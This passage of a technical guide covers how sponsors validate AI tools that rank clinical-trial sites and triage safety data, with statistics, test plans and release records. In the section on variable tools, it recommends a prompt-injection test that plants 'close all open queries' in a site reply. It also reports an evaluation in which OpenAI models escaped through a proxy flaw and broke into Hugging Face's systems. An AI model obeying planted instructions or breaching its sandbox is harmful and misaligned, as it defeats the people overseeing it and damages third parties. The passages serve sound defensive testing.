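| Roche, ideal trial with 20 similar sites | 25% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Roche, ideal trial with 20 similar sites | 50% | 98% | 0.2% |
| Roche, simulation based on its current trials | 25% | 21% | 1.4% |
| Roche, simulation based on its current trials | 50% | 49% | 1.4% |
| Boehringer, simulated trial with 490 sites | 25–75% | 87.5% | 15% |
| Boehringer, simulated trial with 172 sites | 25% | 89% | 40.5% |
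| Merck, real deviations in past trials | Unknown | 20% | Not calculated |

Boehringer's tool found eight of the nine under-reporting sites (89%), but it also flagged about 66 of the 163 sound sites. A monitor would have had to look into about 74 sites to find those eight. The company also chose the cut-off separately for each simulated trial to get the best balance of hits and false alarms, so a cut-off fixed in advance might have done worse.

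Merck's result deserves the most weight because Merck tested the tool on real problems. The tool found a fifth of them, even though Merck used a more lenient cut-off than Roche. In trials with many visits, it found 71% of the problems at sites with at least ten patients. At 30% of the sites with deviations, patients had more adverse events than the trial average. Methods that look for low rates cannot find these sites, which may have left out a single event while reporting many others.

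Simulated under-reporting also gives the best evidence on timing. Of the sites that the tool could correctly detect in Boehringer's two trials, about half were detectable after 25% of the study time in one trial and 32% in the other. Koneswarakantha and colleagues did not measure whether a monitor would have noticed the under-reporting sooner.

All three companies belong to the consortium that develops the package, so they were testing their own product, though they do not sell it. Only Boehringer had separate teams create and analyse the data. The tool also assumes that every site draws on the same pool of patients. Sites in central and eastern Europe may report fewer events on average, and the tool could flag them for that reason alone.

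### What monitors found when they visited

Testing a method on planted errors shows only whether it can find those errors. Learning how flagged and unflagged sites compare in a real trial requires visits to both.

In *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*, Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues (2015) describe a senior monitor's visits to 12 sites with high statistical scores and nine comparison sites in a large international trial. The comparison group included low-scoring sites that local staff suspected of having problems. The monitor recorded findings at 11 of the 12 high-scoring sites and two of the nine comparison sites. In this small sample, the score predicted findings better than the suspicions of local staff did. But most of the findings were minor signs of sloppy practice, and Cragg and colleagues counted only one high-scoring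 site with a serious finding.

TEMPER was larger and was the only prospective controlled study of targeted visits in the review by Cragg and colleagues. It ran in three Phase III cancer trials from 2013 to 2016, according to *Monitoring metrics over time*. Staff chose sites to visit using triggers, which are fixed thresholds on measures of site performance. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* explains that they matched each chosen site with one that had met few triggers and visited both. They compared how many visits in each group revealed at least one Major or Critical finding that central monitoring and earlier visits had missed.

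| Major and Critical findings counted | Triggered sites with at least one | Matched sites with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37 of 42 (88%) | 34 of 42 (81%) |
| All except late or missing re-consent | 36 of 42 (86%) | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| All except consent findings of any kind | 29 of 42 (69%) | 19 of 42 (45%) |

On the main measure, the triggers barely separated the two groups, largely because sites in both groups had often handled re-consent late or not at all. Re-consent means asking participants to consent again, for instance when the information about a trial changes. When the researchers excluded re-consent findings from the definition of a problem, the gap grew from 7 to 26 percentage points with the same triggers. No ranking can be of much use if four-fifths of all sites have a "serious problem", which is one more reason to define that term narrowly in the statement of intended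 use.

TEMPER also provides the strongest published evidence against cancelling visits to sites that look sound. Even excluding consent findings, 19 of the 42 sites with few triggers had a Major or Critical problem that nobody had spotted remotely. "Major" covers a wide range, including protocol deviations that make some data questionable without affecting the trial's results, and only 14 of the 312 findings were Critical. But *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings* also reports 25 serious or otherwise notable medical events and 12 endpoints that sites had not reported, across the study's 94 visits. Events that a site never reports are missing from the central database, so a tool that reads only that database can at best infer them from a suspiciously low count.

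The triggers were simple thresholds, and a trained model that combined the same measures might separate the sites better. A vendor that claims this should have results from visits to both low-ranked and high-ranked sites.

### Whether flagged sites improved

The largest studies address the third claim, that monitoring tools make trials better. Both come from CluePoints and use data from its own platform.

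de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2022), in *Does Central Monitoring Lead to Higher Quality?*, followed nine key risk indicators at 1,676 sites in 212 studies. Each site had differed significantly from the rest of its trial on at least one indicator, and the study team had later closed the alert. By then, the statistical score had moved towards the trial average in 83% of alerts. Delays in entering data improved most often (92%) and visits outside the permitted dates least often (66%).

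One alert led to a real improvement in reporting. A cancer trial site had reported no adverse events after 16 patient visits, when the trial average predicted about 13. The study team retrained the site, which then began to report events. Some were dated before the alert, which confirms that the site had been leaving events out. For most of the other alerts, the study measured only whether the flagged number moved closer to the average.

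A site's figures can improve after an alert even if nobody intervenes. Sites get alerts because their figures are extreme, and extreme figures are usually partly due to luck, so later figures tend to be more ordinary. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The 2022 analysis had no comparison group to show how much of the 83% it explained. The researchers plausibly argue that they underestimated the size of some improvements, because six of the nine indicators kept counting data from before the alert, but this does not make up for the missing comparison group.

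The 2024 study by de Viron and colleagues covered 1,111 sites in 159 studies where the data inconsistency score had passed 1.3 and the study team had investigated the problems. The score fell in 83% of cases, and in 64% it ended below 1.3. For comparison, the researchers retrospectively calculated scores for two old trials that had not used central monitoring. In those trials, the score fell at 24 of 43 sites (56%; 95% confidence interval 41% to 70%).

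More than half of the unusual sites therefore became less unusual although nobody was following their scores. The remaining difference of 27 percentage points is the better estimate of what the monitoring achieved, but it is uncertain. The comparison group was only two trials, and their results differed (three of eight sites in one, 21 of 35 in the other). Measurement in those older trials also continued until the trial ended, whereas in the monitored trials it stopped when the team closed its last alert, which it may have done because the figures looked normal again.

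The study also cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, because it excluded alerts that teams had dismissed without an investigation. A lower score does not necessarily mean better data. For example, the ESPS2 centre with the older patients could have lowered its score by enrolling younger ones, without making its data more accurate.

*Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* (Kondo, Kamiyoshihara and colleagues, 2021) examined errors by comparing full and partial checking of source records in a diabetes trial with 67 participants at 11 sites. The trial used no AI. Monitors filled in a 17-item risk checklist for each site every month, and a central team reviewed key risk indicators. At sites that the monitors already knew and had rated as low-risk, they checked only part of the data and visited every three months instead of monthly.

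After the last patient's final visit, the monitors checked all the data they had skipped. They found no errors in the most critical data, such as adverse events, consent and the primary endpoint. The partly checked sites needed 21.8 corrections per participant, and the fully checked sites needed 24.3. Monitors spent 9.67 hours on site per completed participant at the partly checked sites and 11.99 hours at the fully checked sites. This is a reduction of about 19%, although the paper reports a 30% reduction.

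Checking the skipped data afterwards is worth copying because it measures what lighter monitoring misses. But the sites with lighter checks were the ones that monitors already trusted, so their low error counts may reflect how the sites were chosen. The checklist and central review did identify one problem site, which the team returned to full checking.

Randomised studies avoid that bias. Kondo and colleagues describe two, but both compared whole monitoring strategies rather than tools. In ADAMON, which randomised 213 sites, risk-adapted monitoring used less than half the resources of intensive monitoring. Independent auditors found that its rate of serious violations was within a preset margin of the rate under intensive monitoring. In Optimon, the researchers could not show this for their risk-adapted strategy. Less monitoring can therefore be good enough, depending on the strategy.

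### Models that predict risk

Little of the research on AI and trial risk has addressed which site needs attention this week. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence applications in clinical trial risk assessment* (2025) covered 142 studies, 45 of them on operational risk. Most of the 45 predicted whether a drug would win approval or whether a trial would complete its phase. The other nine covered matters such as enrolment, duration or site selection. The operational models were typically trained on trial descriptions from a public registry, which contain no data from individual sites.

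The best models in the review scored above 90% on AUROC, the most common measure. For a site-ranking tool, AUROC would be the probability that a randomly chosen troubled site ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. At 90%, a troubled site in the invented trial would rank below 19 of the 190 sound sites on average, so several troubled sites could miss the top 20. Plain accuracy, the next most common measure, is even less informative. A tool that rated all 200 sites as sound would be 95% accurate but miss every troubled site.

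Nearly all the studies used past data. The review also cites work by Chekroud and colleagues, whose models for predicting patients' outcomes did about as well as chance on trials they had not been trained on. A model that predicts site risk rather than patient outcomes could fail in the same way.

*Harnessing the Power of Quality Assurance Data* shows how weak the signal in audit data can be. Roche's team trained its models on audit findings and tested them across different time periods, to check that they had not merely learned which sites the auditors favoured at the time. The models passed that check, but the data were so noisy that automatic methods for choosing predictors failed, and the team got better results by choosing them by hand. Choosing by hand can make a model look better than it is if the same data are used to choose the predictors and test the model.

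The most relevant newer work is Yang's *Machine learning for site risk prediction in clinical trials* (2026), cited by Wójcik and colleagues. Yang developed a model of site risk and validated it externally, on data from outside the set used to build it. This partly answers the objection that such models only work on familiar trials. However, the validation was retrospective, and the model is for site qualification, when a sponsor decides whether a site is fit to join a trial. A weekly ranking also has to reflect changes during the trial, since a site with an excellent record can lose its experienced coordinator halfway through. A sponsor would therefore need to test a qualification model again before using it for weekly monitoring.

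Wójcik and colleagues scored the evidence for each use of AI from 0 to 8, based on the type of study, how realistic the data were, whether anyone had tested the tool in a working process, and how well the studies reported oversight. Site selection scored 5 and risk-based monitoring scored 3. No use reached 7, the start of the highest band. They devised the scale, which is unvalidated. It does not measure accuracy, so a low score means the evidence for a tool is weak, not that the tool performs badly.

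### Safety signals and language models

The 142 studies in the scoping review include 55 on safety, but these mostly predict a drug's toxicity or side effects, often from its chemical structure. The highest AUROC in the review, 96.6%, comes from this group. Such a model may help a company choose which drug to test. It does not analyze adverse events from a running trial, so its score does not show how well a signal-detection tool will work there.

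The evidence on language models has a similar gap. Wójcik and colleagues gave safety surveillance 4 out of 8 because most of the studies tested models offline on material from outside trials, including reports on marketed drugs. One benchmark they cite, by Elbiach and colleagues (2025), used social media posts and clinical texts. These studies typically measure whether a model can find a mention of a side effect in a text. Detecting a safety signal also requires showing that an event occurs more often than expected. Reports on marketed drugs also differ from trial records in ways that affect false alarms. People usually file these reports because they already suspect the drug, whereas trial investigators record adverse events whatever their cause, and many are unrelated to the treatment.

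For protocol deviations, Wójcik and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Spyroglou and colleagues that uses statistics to look for outliers and a generative language model to analyse the content of the deviations. Each part needs its own performance figures, because the tool can pick the right site and then misdescribe what went wrong there. Wójcik and colleagues say future studies should report false alerts and missed problems for monitoring tools, missed cases and appropriate escalation for safety triage, and how often people had to correct the output of data-cleaning tools.

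The most reliable figures on language models in trials come from a related task, matching patients to trials. TrialGPT, which Jin and colleagues published in 2024, judged whether patients met individual eligibility criteria with 87.3% accuracy and cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study. Newer models may well do better, but accuracy per criterion can overstate how often a model assesses a whole patient correctly. If a trial has 20 criteria and errors are independent, a model with 87.3% accuracy will get all 20 right for only about 7% of patients. In practice, errors tend to cluster in difficult records, so the true figure would probably be higher. The same arithmetic applies to a tool that extracts adverse events from long medical records, so a sponsor should ask the vendor how many records the tool got entirely right.

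## Tests, acceptance criteria and the release decision

The results for simaerep, the package for detecting under-reporting, varied so much between tests that a sponsor cannot rely on the performance reported in a publication or brochure. It has to measure a tool's performance for its own intended use. The sponsor should also set the pass criteria before anyone sees a result, because a tool will nearly always meet a limit chosen afterwards.

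In step 4 of the FDA's draft guidance on AI, the sponsor writes a plan that describes the model and its data, training and evaluation. The sponsor carries out the plan in step 5, reports the results and any departures from the plan in step 6, and judges in step 7 whether the model is adequate for its context of use. The FDA may ask for very little of this for some low-risk models, and for all of it and more for high-risk models. The draft contains no pass marks or sample sizes.

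### Requirements that somebody can test

Each entry in the statement of intended use becomes a requirement with a test and an acceptance criterion. Under EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials*, user requirements are the basis for validation, and the sponsor should take full ownership of them even if the vendor wrote them. The table shows some requirements for the invented ranking tool. The limits and test results in this section are also invented.

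| Requirement | Test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with a serious problem rank near the top | Rank the sites of completed trials week by week, and count the known problem sites that reached the top tenth before anyone discovered the problem | At least half, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 40%, and more than the key risk indicators find |
| The ranking works in all regions | Count false flags by region | No region has more than twice the overall rate |
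| Nobody receives a list built on incomplete or old data | Feed in extracts just inside and just outside each limit | A warning and no list, every time a limit is broken |
| The list does not reveal treatment | Try to predict treatment from the output | No better than chance |
| The same data give the same list | Run 20 extracts ten times each | Identical lists, or at least 18 of the top 20 sites in common if the tool contains a language model |

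The first criterion includes a comparison with the key risk indicators because the monitor would otherwise use those. The draft *Annex 22* on AI in manufacturing, published by PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, sets the same minimum, that a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The sponsor can check this only if it has measured the old process, which few people do before buying a new one.

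### Test data that the developers have not used

Developers fit a model on training data, then use tuning data to choose between versions. In its draft, the FDA calls both development data and expects the sponsor to test the finished model on data used for neither purpose. The FDA avoids the word "validation" for tuning, but many developers use it that way, as does PIC/S in its glossary. If a vendor reports a "validation accuracy" of 92%, the sponsor should therefore ask whether the vendor measured it on the data used to pick the model.

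Test cases can leak into development in less obvious ways. Large hospitals take part in many trials, so a model trained on one trial may recognise a hospital in the next. The sponsor should therefore keep all of a test hospital's records out of the training data, including those from other trials. Test data can also include information recorded after the ranking date. For example, after an audit uncovers invented data, staff open dozens of queries at the site, and a model given the final database will rank the site first because of them. In a fair test, each Monday's ranking uses only what the database contained on that Monday, which the sponsor can reconstruct from the audit trail.

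Repeated testing also makes a test set less reliable. Suppose 20 versions of a tool each find 55% of problem sites. On 60 test cases, their results would vary by chance, and if they varied independently, the best would score about 67%. A team that reported only that score would overstate the tool's performance. PIC/S's draft calls for a record of which data were used for testing, when and how many times, along with access controls and a ban on uncontrolled copies. Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the tool or, in a small organisation, should do so only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data.

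It is hard to prove that test data are independent of a language model's training text, because developers rarely disclose all of that text. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, lists this among the conflicts between such models and the manufacturing draft. Unpublished trials make better test material, because a language model may well have read about published cases such as the ESPS2 fraud, and finding the fraudulent centre in that trial would then prove little.

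The sponsor also has to know which test sites had problems. In its draft, the FDA asks for a description of the reference method, meaning how the sponsor established the right answers, and of how well that method performs. If monitors in a past trial visited only the suspicious sites, the sponsor can't assume the others were free of problems, since the TEMPER visits often revealed problems at sites that had looked sound. Past trials in which monitors visited every site are therefore the most useful for testing.

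### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of problem sites that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of sound sites that it leaves unflagged, or 100% minus the false-alarm rate. Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flags that are correct. For example, a trial has 200 sites, of which 20 have a serious problem. The tool flags every site above a certain score, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%.

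| | Serious problem | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 27 | 43 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 153 | 157 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The tool flags 43 sites. Sixteen of them have a real problem, so the positive predictive value is 37%, and the tool misses four.

Now let only 2% of sites, or four of the 200, have a problem. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool flags on average 3.2 of those four and 29.4 of the 196 sound sites. Only about 10% of its flags are real. The general formula, with *p* for the share of sites that have a problem, is:

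PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

A vendor can report a much higher positive predictive value without changing the tool by testing it on a set with more problem sites. If half the sites in the test set had problems, this tool's positive predictive value would be 84%. A sponsor should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity, and calculate the positive predictive value from the share of problem sites it expects in its own trial. The result is still approximate, because sensitivity can be lower in trials where problems are harder to see.

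### How many flags the monitor can review

Each review in the invented trial takes about 75 minutes, including the phone call. Reviewing the 43 flagged sites and the five random ones would take 60 hours a week, which is more time than one central monitor has. The sponsor can raise the threshold until the monitor has time to review every site on the list.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sites flagged | Real problems | Missed | PPV | Hours, with five random reviews |
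|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 70% | 72 | 18 | 2 | 25% | 96 |
| Middle | 80% | 85% | 43 | 16 | 4 | 37% | 60 |
| High | 55% | 95% | 20 | 11 | 9 | 55% | 31 |

Only the high threshold fits into a working week, so the tool's usable sensitivity is 55%. If the sponsor tested at the middle threshold but then gave the monitor only the top 20 sites, it would base the release decision on a sensitivity figure that does not apply to the tool as used. The sponsor could instead pay for more reviewers. Moving from the high to the middle threshold finds five more problem sites for 29 more hours of review a week, or nearly six hours for each additional site, and the sponsor can decide whether that is worth it.

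### How many known cases a claim requires

The invented test described earlier, in which eight of ten troubled sites ranked in the top 20, is too small to estimate sensitivity precisely. The 95% confidence interval for its 80% sensitivity is about 49% to 94%. If the test had found 16 of 20 troubled sites, the interval would be 58% to 92%, and with 48 of 60 it would be 68% to 88%. The FDA draft calls for a confidence interval with every performance estimate, which would show how precise each estimate is.

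Some uses require a limit on the miss rate, for instance if the sponsor wants to cancel visits to low-ranked sites. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of finding all of *n* independent problem sites is (1 − m)ⁿ. To claim at 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 5%, the sponsor needs enough cases that a tool with a 5% miss rate would rarely get through without a miss:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 59

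About 60 known problem sites are therefore enough if the tool misses none of them. The approximation 3 ÷ *n* for the upper limit after *n* cases without a miss gives nearly the same answer. With one miss the sponsor needs 93 cases, and with two misses 124. Ten cases without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

The cases have to be independent. One problem site observed for 30 weeks is one case, and ten sites that a single careless contractor managed may count as little more than one. A tool with a sensitivity of 55% has no realistic chance of passing such a test, which is a good reason not to use it for cancelling visits. The criteria set above are enough for phone calls.

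In the invented test, the sponsor collects 60 known problem sites from several completed trials. The tool ranks 33 of them in the top tenth (55%; 95% confidence interval 42% to 67%), and the key risk indicators find 24. Both methods find 20 of the sites, the tool alone finds 13, and the indicators alone find four. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to four would occur about one time in 20. The tool passes, but the sponsor has a reason to keep both methods because the indicators found four sites that the tool missed.

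The overall figure also hides a large difference between kinds of problem.

| Problem | Known cases | Found by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tests for the primary endpoint | 20 | 18 |
| Enrolment of ineligible people | 22 | 8 |
| Unreported serious adverse events | 14 | 6 |
| Invented or altered data | 4 | 1 |

More than half of the problems the tool correctly found were missing tests, which a simple count would also find. Four cases of invented data are far too few to measure how well the tool detects it.

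### When real cases are too few

One remedy is to plant errors. A statistician takes data from sound sites in a completed trial and alters them, for example by deleting a quarter of the adverse events or by giving one participant a slightly changed copy of another's blood pressures. The sponsor can create as many test cases as it likes and vary the size of the errors to find how large one must be before the tool detects it. The people who plant the errors should not know how the model works, or they may unintentionally choose ones that it detects easily.

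Catching all sixty planted errors supports a claim only about errors of that kind and size. The tool might still miss data that a coordinator invents more cleverly, or in a way the statistician never imagined. The gap between simaerep's results on simulated and real data suggests how much performance on planted and real errors can differ. PIC/S's draft does not recommend generated test data or labels, and calls for a full justification if they are used. The sponsor should report results on planted and real cases separately.

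Expert adjudication is the other common remedy. Several experienced monitors read a site's records without seeing its rank, and each judges whether the site had a serious problem. Burugupalli and colleagues include structured adjudication in VITAL for cases with no established right answer. They would let automated evaluators, such as a second AI model that grades the first, supplement the experts but not replace them.

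Experts can agree often by chance alone. If two experts each call 10% of sites problematic at random, they will agree on 82% of sites, because both usually answer "sound". An observed agreement of 85% would be little better than that. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Even experts who agree may all be wrong, particularly if they read the same central data as the tool, because they cannot see from a database that a fridge was too warm.

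A sponsor that still has too few cases can narrow the tool's intended use. With 20 real cases, it might reasonably release a tool that prompts phone calls while all routine visits continue, and gather more cases during the trial.

### Tools whose answers vary

Suppose a new version of the ranking tool uses a language model to read the text of open queries. The tester runs the tool ten times on last Monday's extract, and site 112 appears in the top 20 seven times. A tester who ran it only once would have had a 70% chance of seeing the site there and recording a pass. By the same arithmetic as for missed cases, one correct run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, and ten correct runs out of ten are compatible with a rate of up to 26%.

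Repeated runs on one extract also show only how the tool behaves on that extract, so the sponsor has to vary the data as well. Since the sponsor cannot test everything, Burugupalli and colleagues recommend choosing scenarios by risk, to cover typical cases, cases at the limits, foreseeable misuse, and rare failures with serious consequences. They would not require identical wording each time, since a correct summary can be worded in many ways, but the outcomes that matter should stay stable. For site 112, that outcome is whether the monitor phones. A tool can produce stable results that are wrong, so the sponsor still needs the accuracy tests.

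Testers should check an agent's steps as well as its result. In their four applications of VITAL, Burugupalli and colleagues identified failures that a plausible output could conceal, such as a ranking of sites that silently skipped missing information. For the agent that sends queries to sites, the tester should read the log to see which records it opened. The tester should also put an instruction in a site's reply, such as "close all open queries", and check that the agent does not follow it. Finally, the tester should try to edit the database from the agent's own account and confirm that the system blocks the edit, since the ban on editing depends on that block.

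These tests should run where a failure cannot affect the real trial. Burugupalli and colleagues cite an internal evaluation in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in a proxy server, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They conclude that the sponsor should validate the test environment, its network routes and its credentials as part of the system. For the query agent, a simple precaution is to use a test account with no real site addresses.

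The draft Annex 22 for European manufacturing would exclude from critical applications any model that can give different answers to the same input. *EMA's Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop (2026)* reports that a 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing such models, and the agency was still weighing the responses. No such ban exists in clinical trials, so the sponsor has to show that the variation is small enough for the decision the model supports.

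### The sponsor's own set-up

A vendor's test results come from the vendor's data connections and settings, so the sponsor has to repeat the important tests with its own. EMA expects the sponsor to document any difference between the test and live environments and justify why it does not matter. A more specific text may follow, as EMA's June minutes (EMA, 2026) list an annex on computerised systems in GCP, with a mature draft expected late in the year.

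Faulty and late data deserve most of the effort, because a ranking tool can turn them into a normal-looking list.

| Planted fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 189 sites in the extract, then 190 | Warning and no list, then a normal list |
| Laboratory file eight days old, then seven | Warning and no list, then a normal list |
| One country's dates arrive with day and month swapped | The import rejects the file |
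| A quarter of one region's adverse event reports go missing in transfer | Warning, because the record counts do not match the source |
| A site enters three weeks of visits in one day | No jump in rank, because the tool uses visit dates |
| Two hospitals merge and one site appears under two numbers | One entry on the list |

A site that is three weeks behind on data entry can look as if it is under-reporting adverse events. To test for this, the tester can take a site with sound reporting from a completed trial, delay its data by five, ten and twenty days, and check its rank each time. If the site reaches the top 20 after a ten-day delay, the statement's 21-day limit is too long.

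The tester should also check why the tool flagged a site. PIC/S's draft makes reviewing the features behind a model's decisions part of approving the test results. If the tool flags a site with invented blood pressures only because its forms were late, it may miss another site that invents data but submits its forms on time.

A separate test should check whether the tool's output reveals who received the drug. It is safest to run this test on data from a completed trial of a similar drug, where the treatment codes are already open. Suppose an anomaly tool flags 100 participants in a trial that gave the drug to half its participants, and 70 of those flagged took the drug. Chance alone would produce a result that high less than once in 10,000 tries, so the flags partly reveal treatment and blinded staff should not see them. For a site ranking, a statistician can check whether sites with a larger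 share of participants on the drug tend to rank higher, especially among small sites. If a tool reveals treatment during a live trial, the sponsor should document this and assess its effect on the results, under clause 4.1.4 of ICH E6(R3).

### The silent run

In a silent run, the tool works on live data from the trial, but nobody running the trial sees the output. Unlike tests on data from past trials, a silent run can show whether the laboratory file arrives on time, whether this protocol causes the model to make errors, and how much the list changes from week to week.

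A twelve-week run suits the invented trial because monitors visit every site once in that time. They visit high- and low-ranked sites alike and do not know the ranks, so their findings give a fair comparison. The tester uses each site's rank from the Monday before its visit, so that the visit cannot influence the rank. In the invented run, monitors find a serious problem at 20 of the 200 sites. The tool had ranked 11 of these in the top 20, along with nine of the other 180. This matches the results from past trials, although the margin of error is wide with only 20 cases, and the visits will have missed some problems too.

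It also matters whether the false flags fall on the same sites each week. If they fell on different sound sites at random each week, 46% of the sound sites would reach the top 20 at least once in 12 weeks, and the monitor would phone about 83 of them unnecessarily. If the same nine sites stay on the list, there are fewer calls, but the model is probably misreading something about those sites.

Six of the nine false flags in the silent run come from the 40 sound sites in central and eastern Europe. The false-alarm rate there is 15%, against 2% elsewhere and 5% overall, so the tool fails its regional criterion. Sites in that region may simply report fewer adverse events, as Koneswarakantha and colleagues warned about their own tool. Because the list has only 20 places, these false flags also take places from sites in other regions that may have real problems. Regional sensitivity is much harder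 to check, because a region with 15 known problem sites and no misses could still have a true miss rate of 18%.

Participants lose no protection during the run, because the usual monitoring continues. The tester, who works outside the trial team, may still see signs that a participant is in danger. The plan should specify whom to tell. If the tester reports a danger, they should leave that participant's site out of the comparison, because the tool's output has influenced the trial.

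### Deviations and failed criteria

Few test plans are carried out exactly as written. In the invented test, three of the 60 cases came from an old trial whose files would not load. The sponsor counts them as misses, giving a sensitivity of 55% (33 of 60), and records the reason. Leaving them out would raise the sensitivity to 58%. Under PIC/S's draft, any departure from the plan, failed criterion or unused test data calls for an investigation and a full justification.

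When the evidence falls short, as in the regional failure here, step 7 of the FDA draft gives the sponsor five options. The sponsor can bring in other evidence to rely less on the model; test more rigorously or add development data, for example from more sites in the region; add controls; change the modelling approach; or reject or revise the context of use. The options do not include raising the limit from twice to three times the overall rate.

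In the hypothetical trial, the sponsor has the monitor compare a flagged site's adverse event rate with the regional average before phoning the site, if it is in central or eastern Europe. The vendor is meanwhile developing a model that makes this comparison automatically. The sponsor's decision to use this control is defensible because a false flag leads only to an unnecessary phone call, and every site still receives its monitoring visits.

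### The release record

The release record should allow someone who was not present to understand how the decision was made. Burugupalli and colleagues propose adding a short record on top of the full evidence file. It lists the few claims that must be true for the decision to hold, the evidence that influenced the decision, and the findings against it, so that a favourable summary does not hide a failed test. It also names who approved the decision and notes any substantial dissent.

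They propose that quality and governance staff approve the validation strategy, the remaining risk and how deviations are handled. In the invented trial, the tool's owner accepts the remaining risk and the quality lead confirms that the testing followed the plan. Neither of them built the tool or has a travel budget that depends on it.

| Entry | Release record for the invented tool |
|---|---|
| Decision | Released for this trial only, under statement version 1.0 with software version 2.1, to help choose which sites to phone, which documents to request and where to propose an extra visit |
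| Claims | The top 20 contains about half of the sites with a serious problem, and more than the key risk indicators find. Incomplete or old data produce a warning. The list does not reveal treatment. |
| Evidence | Past trials: 33 of 60 known problem sites found (95% confidence interval 42% to 67%), against 24 for the indicators. Silent run: 11 of 20 found, nine of 180 sound sites flagged. No link between rank and treatment in a completed trial. Five of six data-fault tests passed. |
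| Evidence against | Regional criterion failed. Four problem sites found only by the indicators. Three test cases would not load and count as misses. |
| Open defects | Too many false flags in central and eastern Europe. A merged hospital appears twice on the list; the owner corrects this by hand each Monday. |
| Not established | Whether the tool finds invented data: only four real cases, one of them found. |
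| Restrictions | All prohibitions in the statement apply. The monitor checks regional averages before phoning sites in central and eastern Europe, and continues to review the key risk indicators. |
| Fallback | Key risk indicators alone, whenever the tool withholds the list or the owner suspends it |
| Reopen the decision if | Visits in any 12 weeks find serious problems at more than 12 sites outside the top 20; the list reveals treatment; or the software, data sources, protocol or permitted decisions change |
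| Approved by | Head of central monitoring (owner) and quality lead, with signatures and dates. Dissent: the trial statistician wanted the regional defect fixed first. |

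## Decisions kept by people and checks before acting on an output

Under the release record, the central monitor may use the weekly ranking to choose which sites to phone. A call can reveal something the monitor has no authority to settle, such as a hospital admission the site never reported. The sponsor therefore has to specify, before go-live, who makes each decision that could follow from a flag and what the tool may contribute to it.

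### Who decides

E6(R3) assigns most of these decisions to the investigator or the sponsor, and has no rules on what software may contribute to them. Clause numbers in the table refer to EMA's text. Everything without a clause number is advice, including both columns on the tool.

| Decision | Who decides | Permitted role of the tool | Prohibited role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care of a participant | A qualified physician who is an investigator or sub-investigator, or another health professional where local rules allow (2.7.1) | Pointing out an abnormal result | Changing a dose; holding up care until a score arrives |
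| Whether an adverse event is serious | The investigator; the sponsor's safety physician may upgrade it | Highlighting a phrase such as "kept in overnight" in a report marked non-serious | Downgrading an event |
| Whether the drug caused it | The investigator (2.7.2(b)); the safety physician adds a second opinion | Collecting dates, laboratory values and similar cases | Proposing an answer before the physician has given one |
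| Expedited safety report | The sponsor (3.13.2(b)), through the safety physician | Sorting the queue; finding missing fields; drafting the description | Ruling a case out; delaying a report |
| Unblinding | The investigator in an emergency (2.11); otherwise the people listed in the sponsor's procedure | Logging requests | Storing treatment codes; estimating who takes the drug |
| Closing a site | The sponsor (3.12.3), through the clinical operations lead and the quality lead | Listing earlier findings and repeated problems | Closing a site or suspending its enrolment because of a score |
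| Excluding data | The sponsor, under criteria fixed in advance (3.16.2(d)), through the trial statistician | Picking out records for someone to check against the source | Removing records; suggesting new criteria after unblinding |
| Stopping the trial | The sponsor, often on the recommendation of a data monitoring committee (3.9.7) | Preparing tables that the committee's statistician checks | Starting or blocking a stop; showing the committee's data to the trial team |

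The sponsor may be a company with thousands of employees. Under clause 3.3, it should determine roles and allocate its activities before they begin. Naming one person and a deputy for each decision goes further than the clause, but it prevents a flag raised on Friday afternoon from going unassigned until Monday.

No clause specifies who judges whether an event is serious. In practice the investigator has to do it first, because the duty to report serious events to the sponsor immediately depends on that judgement. Under ICH E2A, the guideline on expedited reporting, a case counts as a suspected reaction if either the investigator or the sponsor suspects the drug. A sponsor's physician can therefore add a suspicion but cannot dismiss the investigator's, and it would make little sense to let software do so.

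National law can be stricter than ICH E6(R3). Under clause 3.12.3 of the guideline, a sponsor should consider ending a site's participation if significant noncompliance persists despite attempts to correct it. Under the US investigational drug regulations, the sponsor must promptly either secure an investigator's compliance or end that investigator's participation. Both rules depend on what the investigator did, and a high rank from an AI tool cannot establish that.

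Once the sponsor knows who received which treatment, data should be changed only in exceptional circumstances and with the investigator's authorisation, and the sponsor should report the changes in the clinical trial report (3.16.2(e)). Parties other than the sponsor can also stop a trial. An ethics committee can withdraw its approval, and an investigator can end their own involvement (2.6).

The table bans tools from suggesting that an event is unrelated to the drug, because a physician who reads the suggestion first may no longer give an independent opinion. This ban is a precaution, as nothing in E6(R3) prohibits such suggestions.

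### Approval, supervision and later review

People can approve each of an AI tool's actions beforehand, supervise the tool with the power to stop it, or review its work afterwards. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches the form of oversight to the risk. In one of its clinical trial examples, a researcher reviews the participants a model selects as eligible. In another, a model processes non-serious adverse events on its own and passes the difficult ones to a person.

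In the adverse event example, the reports that most need human review are serious ones that the model misclassifies as non-serious, and it may never pass them to a person. Supervision is defensible here only if a person judges each report's seriousness before it enters the automated route. A safety physician should also read a random sample of the reports that the model handled alone.

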